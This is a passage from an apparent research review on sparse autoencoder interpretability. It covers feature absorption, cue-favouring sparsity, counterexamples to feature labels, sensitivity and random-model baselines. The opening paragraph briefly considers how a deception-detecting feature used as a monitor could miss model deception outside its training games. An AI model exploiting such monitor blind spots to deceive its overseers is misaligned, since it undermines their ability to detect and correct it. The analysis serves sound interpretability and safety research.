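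A second post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, considers what this could mean for monitoring. Suppose an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk has a feature that fires on strategic deception. The model may have no variable for deception. Its deceptive moves may come from a more general variable for power dynamics and happen to cluster together in these two games. A monitor that used the SAE feature would then miss deception elsewhere. Training the SAE on the same text as the model wouldn't necessarily help, because a pattern can be common in that text without the model using it.

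These are thought experiments, but there is some evidence from a real model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the SAE has to match. They fed its reconstruction through the rest of GPT-2 small and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

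The KL divergence measures how far the predictions with the SAE in place, $\hat{y}$, are from the original ones, $y$. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with weight $\phi$. An SAE trained this way could preserve the predictions by sending the computation through a different pathway, so the group also trained a version that had to match the activations of later layers. They compared three SAEs for layer 6 that did similar damage to GPT-2's predictions:

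| What the SAE had to match | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE used about twice as many features per token as the other two, but the predictions were no better. Much of its dictionary therefore seems to describe details that matter little to the output.

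Braun and colleagues found that a standard SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 faithfully reproduced variation in the activations that barely affected the model's predictions, because its loss rewards doing so. The activations vary most along a direction that mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest. When the group replaced the values along this direction at all later tokens with values from other texts, GPT-2's predictions barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.01). The same edit had a larger effect along each of the other 29 directions they tried. The standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from the direction of greatest variation, while an SAE trained on predictions and later activations had only 2. The group didn't ablate the 593 features one by one, and each also points partly in other directions, so some of them may well matter.

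Commenters on the Apollo Research post objected that we can check whether the model uses a feature by intervening on it, and that a readable description of the activations is valuable even if the model divides them up differently. The researchers replied that if we need the model's later computations to identify its features, then studying one layer's activations in isolation hasn't worked. They also agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may be" in the title. I think both sides are right about different uses, because intervening on a bad feature can rule it out without revealing the better one that the SAE failed to learn.

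An SAE can also merge variables that the model represents separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features of a model always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. For example, if every apology in the data is in formal language, one SAE feature could cover both apology and formality. We might label it "apology" and find that ablating it makes the text less formal but no less apologetic.

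Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, criticise the usual labelling methods for assuming that every feature has a meaning to find in the text. Their remedy is to interpret features from weights, without activation data, and then check the interpretations by ablation.

### How sparsity favours simple cues

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE keep a word that accompanies a behaviour and lose most of the behaviour itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, prove this for a simplified case. They have in mind the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before answering. Certain words, such as "wait", recur in these texts, while the phrasing and the steps vary. They model the activation vector on such a text as

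$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents the varied part of the behaviour, and $b$ sets the size of that part. The average squared length of $\mathbf{g}$ is 1, and it is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to one another and to $\mathbf{v}_1$.

The proof gives the SAE every advantage by assuming that its dictionary $\mathbf{W}$ already contains exactly these $k$ directions. The only remaining question is which activations $\mathbf{z}$ minimise

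$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each one separately. The best solution moves each value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The cue therefore gets an activation of $\max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$. The varied part shrinks in the same way in each of its $k-1$ directions. As $k$ grows, the same total is spread over more directions, so more of the values fall below $\lambda/2$ and become zero.

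The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} (z_i^\star)^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The left side is the average energy (squared length) that the best solution, $\mathbf{z}^\star$, recovers from the varied part, whose original average energy was $b^2$. For a fixed $\lambda$ and $b$, the limit shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, while the cue's activation doesn't depend on $k$.

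When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue's activation is 0.75 for every value of $k$. By the exact formula in the proof, the SAE recovers about 66% of the varied part's energy when that part has one direction, 15% when it has 16, and 0.24% when it has 100.

A feature for "wait" would then separate reasoning from other text very well, and could easily get the label "reasoning". But nearly everything else about the reasoning would be in the reconstruction error, which a careful ablation leaves in place, so ablating the feature would remove the cue and leave the reasoning largely intact. This account fits experiments by Ma and colleagues, who made many supposed reasoning features fire by inserting a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text.

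The theorem is about an idealised calculation that leaves out SAE training, though, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for those experiments. A real SAE learns its own dictionary, which has far more entries than the model has dimensions, so it could give separate features to common ways of reasoning. Real variation is also probably spread unevenly, and any direction with enough variation would survive the penalty.

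The exponential result also applies only to an L1 penalty. For TopK SAEs, which keep the $K$ largest activations at full strength, Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered share of the varied part's energy is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With $K = 50$ and 2,000 varied directions, this allows up to 46%, so it rules out much less. Neither result shows what the model uses. A model might well rely on the word "wait" to start checking its work. The cue feature would then have an effect, but not the one its label suggests.

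### Split and absorbed features

Sparsity also affects how an SAE divides up concepts. In another example from the Apollo Research post, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle, but then two features would have to fire for every object. If it instead learns one feature for each kind of object, only one has to fire, so training favours this. We would then find a "blue square" feature even though the model's later layers don't use that combination.

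Larger SAEs often divide one feature of a smaller SAE into several more specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that represent a word's first letter. In one SAE, they found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Ablating only one would leave the other in place, so we could underestimate how much the model relies on the letter. But both features are easy to find, and Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem.

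Some feature splits seem to matter more for reconstruction than for prediction. Braun and colleagues' standard SAE had separate features for the "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", but their SAE trained on predictions and later activations had features that covered a broad range of contexts.

A more serious problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing on some cases because a more specific feature fires in its place. In an SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

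To find which feature carried the information that "short" starts with S, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect words that start with S and compared its direction with the features' directions. Feature 1085 was about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as feature 6510, the main "starts with S" feature, but it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally fires. It therefore added roughly as much "starts with S" information to the residual stream as feature 6510 normally does.

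They then tested this causally by ablating features while the model named the first letter of each word. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. On "short", ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, had a far larger effect than ablating any other. When they first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model was getting the word's first letter from the "short" feature, which we couldn't have guessed from its label. The "starts with S" feature is already off on this word, so ablating it would do nothing.

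Training leads to this because a combined feature can reduce the L1 penalty. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and both have length one. Two separate features need an activation of 1 each to rebuild the sum of these directions, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2. A combined feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector exactly with a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty is lower provided that the general feature stays off whenever the combined feature fires.

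Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four concepts, each with its own direction in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. When they changed the data so that the second concept could occur only alongside the first, the first concept's feature did not activate whenever the second was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The experiment used no language model, so absorption can't be just a result of how models store letters.

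The group found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features do not activate at all and ablating one other feature has a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest.

Their measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter from the word itself to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so ablating features on the original word has little effect. An accurately labeled feature can therefore also have little effect because the model has already used the information it describes and copied it elsewhere.

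Changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't seem to be enough to prevent absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima of the training objective, where adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve the objective. The paper's theorem covers concepts that divide into more specific ones, as when one feature represents Border Collies and another represents all other dog breeds.

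*Matryoshka SAEs* address the problem by training several nested dictionaries at once, so the first features have to produce a decent reconstruction on their own and tend to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they have much less absorption and splitting in Gemma 2 2B, but don't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) adds that they mainly reduce "hard" absorption, in which the general feature doesn't fire at all. They can still have a softer form, in which the general feature presumably fires but too weakly.

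### The right direction, but no activation

Researchers sometimes find a feature by its direction instead of by the texts that activate it. They start with a direction they already know or have found with a probe, and look for the SAE feature whose direction is closest to it, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their truth probe. But a feature's direction comes from the decoder, while the encoder determines when the feature fires, so a feature can have the expected direction without firing on the expected texts.

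Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how often geometric and causal tests disagree in a toy network whose true directions are known. The network compressed 32 concepts into 8 dimensions, representing 22 and dropping the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the most similar direction. A cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a good match, where 1 means the directions are identical. Bal then presented each concept alone, ablated the matched feature and measured the change in the network's output.

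In the best SAE, which kept 4 activations per input, 2 of the 22 matched features (9%) never fired when their concept was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a deliberately weak SAE, which kept 13 activations per input, this happened with 17 of 22 (77%).

The abstract wrongly describes the 77% as features that passed the 0.90 bar. Bal's account mentions only one of the 17 as above the bar, with a similarity of 0.92. In that SAE, only about 11% of the concepts had a good match. For most of the 17, the "matched" feature was just the closest available, and it isn't surprising that a feature with the wrong direction fails to respond.

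Bal later repeated the experiment with settings that make the training exactly reproducible, and this time counted only the good matches:

| | Best SAE | Weak SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a good match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Good matches that never fired | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

These are the better figures to cite, though the weak SAE's results depend a lot on the training run. The share of concepts with a good match went from about 11% to 82%, and on a different operating system the last count was 4 of 19. Bal regards the main finding as unchanged, which is fair for the best SAE but generous for the weak one.

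All five failures in the re-run came from the toy network storing some concepts as pairs with opposite directions, not from poor training. Elhage and colleagues had also found such pairs. Concepts 1 and 8 were one pair, and the best SAE learned a single feature for both, feature 78. SAE activations can't be negative, so this feature fired every time concept 1 was present and never for concept 8. The similarity score didn't depend on sign, so feature 78 counted as a nearly perfect match for both concepts.

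Feature 78 was useless for detecting concept 8, but it could still be used to steer it. When Bal pushed the feature's activation below zero, the output for concept 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. An ablation test alone would have led us to dismiss the feature.

I read this as a warning about one way of choosing features rather than about labels in general. Nobody who looked at the inputs that activate feature 78 would have named it after concept 8. The risk is greatest for someone who starts from a probe. Two simple checks reduce it, which are keeping the sign of the match and confirming that the feature fires when the concept is present.

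Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features never fired. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate. Some features were also the closest match for several unrelated concepts. One was closest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the closest feature may have little to do with the concept.

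### Grammar features that change nothing

A feature can also fire at exactly the right times and still have no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules, so they knew which variables a model would need to write valid text. They then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer of each two-layer model.

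One language consisted of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes before its arguments, so "plus 3" needs one more expression to complete the sum. The group found a feature that fired exactly when one more expression was needed, which looks like part of a counter. If the model used this feature, fixing it at a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression, and fixing it at a low value should have made the model continue. They tried this on four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. Whether they fixed the feature at zero, at its highest value or at the negative of that value, the model still generated 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions.

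A similar result held for a simplified version of English. One feature fired only on adjectives, which in this language always come directly before a noun. Fixing the feature at a range of values while the model generated text had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

The arithmetic model must keep track of the count somehow, since more than 99% of its output was valid. It may read the count from other directions, or have a backup that makes up for the edit. Menon and colleagues didn't determine which, so their experiment doesn't explain why these features weren't needed.

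Their proposed solution was to reward causal effects during training, by adding a third term to the SAE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}$$

To compute the new term, they took a token's list of feature activations, $l_1$, and the most similar list from another token in the same sequence, $l_2$. They mixed the two in a random proportion $\mu$ and ran the rest of the model, $g$, on the mixture. The term measures how far the result is from the same mixture of the two original outputs:

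$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\|\,g(\mu l_1 + (1-\mu) l_2) - \big(\mu\, g(l_1) + (1-\mu)\, g(l_2)\big)\big\|^2$$

(They used the mean squared difference, which is the same up to a constant factor.) A small value means that moving the features part of the way from one token to the other also moves the output part of the way.

With this term, the SAE for the English model learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output in the expected way. For example, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely to come next. But once the edits noticeably changed the mix of words, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. The method also didn't find such features for the arithmetic language or a third language made of matched brackets.

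Menon and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this pattern. The new term rewards features whose effect on the output is close to linear. In their version of English, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb depends only on that word, so the last layer's MLP can compute it from one token. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which requires attention to earlier words. Counting brackets or unfinished expressions also requires attention, and attention is much less linear. The new term therefore produced features with clear effects partly by favouring the parts of the computation where effects are close to linear.

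Larger models seem to have a similar divide. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which represent fixed information such as facts, from "pointer-like" features, which take part in operations that depend on context. Value-like features more often had structured effects, although these usually spread over several directions in later layers. Pointer-like features had mostly diffuse effects. Few features of either kind had the same simple effect everywhere, so a feature can matter to the model and still seem to do little when we raise or lower it and average the effect over many texts.

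## Do feature explanations survive counterexamples?

We can also test a feature's label by changing the text and measuring the feature, instead of changing the feature and measuring the output as the intervention studies do. A feature labelled "coffee" should fire on texts about coffee, whatever their wording, and stay off on other texts. A counterexample to a label is either a *false positive*, where the feature fires on a text the label doesn't apply to, or a *false negative*, where the feature stays off on a text the label does apply to.

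Such a test doesn't measure the model's output, so it can't tell us whether the model uses the feature.

### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on their own short texts. Some labels held up well. Feature 9463 at layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

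Feature 30028 at layer 29 has almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it also fires on "coffin". It seems to respond to the token "coff" in any word that begins with it. Its effect on the output fits this reading. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin". When the group pushed the feature far below zero, the model avoided that word and used alternatives such as "casket".

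They found similar problems with other labels:

- A feature for "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone, so its label has both kinds of counterexample.
- A feature for climate change fires on almost 97% of all tokens.

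Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such labels are. The group also argues that features for strings of letters undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. The coffin case doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because feature 30028 may have a simple meaning, and the label "the token 'coff'" would have passed this test.

### Why top examples hide both errors

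A describer usually sees passages on which the feature fires strongly. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on "coffee" and "coffin", but "coffee" is 50 times as common in the text collection. The chance that ten top passages all contain "coffee" is $(50/51)^{10}$, or about 82%. A describer who sees only those ten has no reason to mention "coffin". If the feature fires slightly less strongly on "coffin", that word may never appear in the top passages. The top passages thus depend on what the collection contains, as in the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

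False negatives are missing because every passage on the list activates the feature, so a passage about coffee that doesn't activate it can't appear there. Making the list longer or sampling passages with weaker activations doesn't help.

Scoring the label on new text can reveal both errors, but only if the text includes cases where the label is wrong. Random web passages rarely mention coffins, so a label that is wrong about coffins scores almost as well as a correct one. To find such errors, someone has to search for counterexamples or write them.

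### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Ma and colleagues did this for features that supposedly represent reasoning. They began, as several earlier studies had, by contrasting two kinds of text. One set was 1,000 short passages of written-out reasoning, from either hard maths problems or a broader set of questions, and the other was 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by the gap between the two sets' averages, measured as Cohen's $d$, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

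This procedure picks up any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. In the two Gemma 3 models, the maths problems and the broader questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at the same layer. If these were mainly features for general reasoning, we would expect more overlap.

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

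- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The contrast checks only the first of these. To check the second, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few into web text, for example by putting three at the start of a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and kept whichever raised the feature's activation most.

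They ran this test in 22 set-ups, which differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or method of ranking features. The table covers the 20 that ranked features by Cohen's $d$.

| Model | Set-ups | Candidates with at least a small rise ($d \ge 0.2$) | Candidates with a large rise ($d \ge 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 59–77% | 25–46% |
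| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The paper's main result is that 45% to 90% of candidates fire after injection. That range covers the 14 set-ups in the first three rows and includes small effects. Across all 22 set-ups, the range is 43% to 96%, with the highest figures coming from two other ranking methods. Large effects were less common, occurring for 44% of candidates in the 14 main set-ups and for very few in the Gemma 2 models. Many candidates are clearly word detectors, but how many depends heavily on the model and on how large an effect we require.

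Averages can make the effect look more uniform than it is. In one Gemma 3 12B set-up, injection raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, nearly matching their mean of 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few very active features account for most of the match between the means. Ma and colleagues don't report inserting random words as a control, so some of the small effects may come from disrupting the passage.

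### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidates hardly responded to injected tokens ($d$ below 0.2). Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute up to 20 of these per set-up. It used the passages and tokens that most activated a feature to propose what the feature might be detecting. Then it wrote ordinary text that fitted this pattern, and reworded the reasoning passages to avoid it.

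The researchers ran each attempt through the model under study. A false positive counted only if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages, and a false negative counted only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 features analysed in the main set-ups met all the criteria, and neither did any in 126 further analyses with other models and ranking methods.

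Feature 1123 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is a typical case. It fired on a passage that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many stickers Jane has left. Gemini produced a false positive about routine maintenance: "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." For a false negative, Gemini restated the sticker problem without the narrator. Jane starts with 7 stickers, gives away 4, and subtraction gives the number left. The feature stayed off, although the arithmetic is the same. It seems to detect a writing style in which a narrator says "I" and "first" and does things "effectively" or "thoroughly".

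This fits the group's theorem that sparsity favours simple cues, but the counterexamples are more persuasive because they come from real SAEs.

### Are the criteria too strict?

A search for counterexamples can show that a label fails, but it doesn't measure how often. With up to 50 attempts of each kind, a feature could behave correctly on 94% of them and still be refuted. Most features failed much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and about three-quarters took no more than two rounds. For those features, at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind must have produced a counterexample.

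The quality of the counterexamples is a bigger worry. Another passage that activated feature 1123 describes someone planning how to answer a question about AI research. The rewording drops the planning and says only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so even a perfect reasoning feature should not have activated on it. Some false positives are also debatable. One, for a different feature, plans a book review step by step, which many people would call reasoning. Gemini also made the final judgement on each feature, and the test has no positive control because nobody knows of a feature that should pass.

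The two tests also leave some candidates unresolved. About 18% of those in the main set-ups responded weakly to injected tokens ($d$ between 0.2 and 0.5), and Ma and colleagues didn't try to refute them further. Such a weak response is little evidence that a feature only detects words.

The results are therefore good evidence that contrasting two kinds of text mostly finds features for wording and style, but weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it.

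A different objection is that a feature might detect "therefore" and still take part in reasoning. Language models reason partly by writing, and each word they write affects what they write next. Several studies have found that features of this kind affect how models solve problems:

- Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, amplified features that are active on the vocabulary of reasoning. Performance on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.2%, and the written reasoning became 20.5% longer.
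- *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that first looks for features that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then keeps those that control the strategy best. Steering with them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points by redirecting models from wrong paths to correct ones.
- Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features from runs in which a small Pythia model reasoned step by step into runs in which it didn't. This made the right answer more likely.

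Ma and colleagues reply that amplifying a feature for "wait" may improve the model's reasoning only by making it write "wait". This reply is plausible and compatible with the objection. Even when counterexamples show that the label "reasoning" is wrong, they can't show that the feature is unimportant.

Their own steering experiment doesn't settle the question. They tested Gemma 3 12B on competition maths problems (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) while amplifying the three top-ranked features for maths reasoning at layer 22, one at a time.

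| Feature amplified | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Two of the scores are below that, which suggests the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The group tried only one strength, twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and didn't steer with random features for comparison. The lower scores could simply come from steering too strongly.

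### How often features miss

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fires on new text similar to the text that activates it, rather than searching for failures. They call this probability the feature's *sensitivity*. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the feature, mostly those that activate it most strongly, and asked for ten more of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. GPT-4.1-mini never saw a description of the feature, so a bad description can't explain a low score.

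They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24).

The failures seem to be real rather than a result of GPT-4.1-mini writing bad passages. People compared new passages with a feature's original ones without knowing whether the new ones had activated it. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

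Tian and colleagues conclude that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 6% is a modest share. The true figure could be quite different, because they had to leave out most features. They needed 15 activating passages for each feature from 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features, and they dropped features that often stayed off when they shortened those passages. The second filter alone removed 79% of the features they had collected from SAEs of this size. It probably favours simple features that don't need much context.

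Most features do well here, even though every feature that Ma and colleagues analysed failed, because the two tests measure different things. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to preserve whatever the original passages had in common, including their wording, while Gemini deliberately changed the wording. A feature for "First, I need to" could get a perfect sensitivity score, because all the new passages would contain that phrase, and still fail as a feature for reasoning. High sensitivity shows that a feature responds consistently to *something* its top examples share, but not that the label names the right thing.

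### How the TopK budget affects sensitivity

A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring features, so a feature can also drop out because other features score higher. If it ranks just inside the top $K$, a small change in wording can move another feature above it, even though its own score has barely changed.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o reword short texts and counted how many features active on the original stayed active on the reworded version. They trained SAEs of three sizes, with three values of $K$ for each size, and looked mainly at "rare" features, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors.

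| What they varied | Values | Share of rare features that stayed active |
|---|---|---|
| Active features allowed, $K$ | 32 / 64 / 128 | 64.5% / 59.1% / 49.7% |
| Size of the dictionary | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 57.5% / 58.9% / 57.0% |

Raising $K$ made the SAE's reconstruction more accurate but its rare features less dependable, while the size of the dictionary made little difference. Features' distance from the cutoff explains much of this. In an SAE with $K = 128$, the researchers sorted all active features into eight equal groups by how far they were above the cutoff. After rewording, 94% of the features in the closest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the furthest.

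In one example, a sentence saying that the band BIGBANG "transcends language" was reworded to say that it "surpasses language barriers". One feature fell from 128th place to 155th, and the SAE keeps only the top 128. The feature was barely active in the original sentence, and may not have been active at all, because the SAE also sets a selected feature to zero when its score is negative.

Some of these losses are correct, since a feature for the word "transcends" should switch off when the word disappears. Huang and colleagues accept that some features represent wording. They averaged each text's activation vectors into one before applying the SAE, which they had trained on single tokens, so the percentages may differ in ordinary use.

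A modified training method keeps features that are active on a text ranked above their competitors when the text is reworded. On new texts, this raised the share of rare features that stayed active in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. It made no clear difference in Gemma 2 9B.

Tian and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 92–94% with 65,000 features to 85–87% with a million, and rose when more features were active at once.

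The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement about $K$. Tian and colleagues started mostly from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. With a larger $K$, such a feature can fire more weakly on similar texts and still count as on, so it should miss fewer of them. Huang and colleagues started from every feature that was on, however weakly. A larger $K$ adds features that only just qualify, and these are the easiest to lose. The same SAE could therefore look more reliable or less reliable as $K$ grows, depending on whether we follow its features from the texts that activate them most strongly or from all the texts that activate them.

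## Can interpretability scores tell learned features from random ones?

Text is full of patterns, so a feature can respond reliably to one of them, and have an accurate description, even if the language model has learned nothing. To find out whether a high score is evidence of learning, researchers compute the same score for a *random baseline*, in which random numbers replace something that training would normally produce. If an SAE only matches the random baseline, its score isn't evidence that it has learned something, though it may have learned something that the score doesn't measure.

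Researchers can either randomise the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it, or keep the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various layers. They compared five versions of each model:

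- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the start
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

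For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features. The group scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether a description picks out the right tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Heap and colleagues show the average scores only in graphs, where the trained and random models are close together and the control is far below them. They also list individual scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model, which are averaged in the table below. The last column gives average entropy, a measure of how many different tokens a feature fires on, which is 0 if the feature fires on only one.

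| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Explanation score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Control (noise instead of tokens) | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Sixteen features are too few to rank the first four versions, but their similar scores are consistent with the graphs. In the two deepest layers listed, the trained model's four features average 0.71, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the random versions. So the trained model's scores were, if anything, lower in the layers where we would expect its most abstract features.

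The explanation scores also didn't reflect some differences between good and bad SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the group trained a tiny SAE with only twice as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and allowed only four to fire at a time. It was clearly worse at reconstruction than the full-sized SAEs, but its explanation scores were similar. The scores were still sensitive to the amount of training, and fell sharply in the later layers when the group trained an SAE on only a million tokens.

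### Why a random network has readable features

Most features in the random models seem to detect only one or a few tokens. One at layer 24 fires on the word "vegetables" and scores 0.96, and one at layer 28 fires on the ampersand and has a perfect score. These descriptions are accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

A random model can still have such features because its weights, though random, stay the same from one text to the next. It gives "vegetables" the same starting vector every time, and its layers turn that vector into something similar every time. Heap and colleagues show why this preserves the structure that SAEs look for. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions plus a little noise,

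$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

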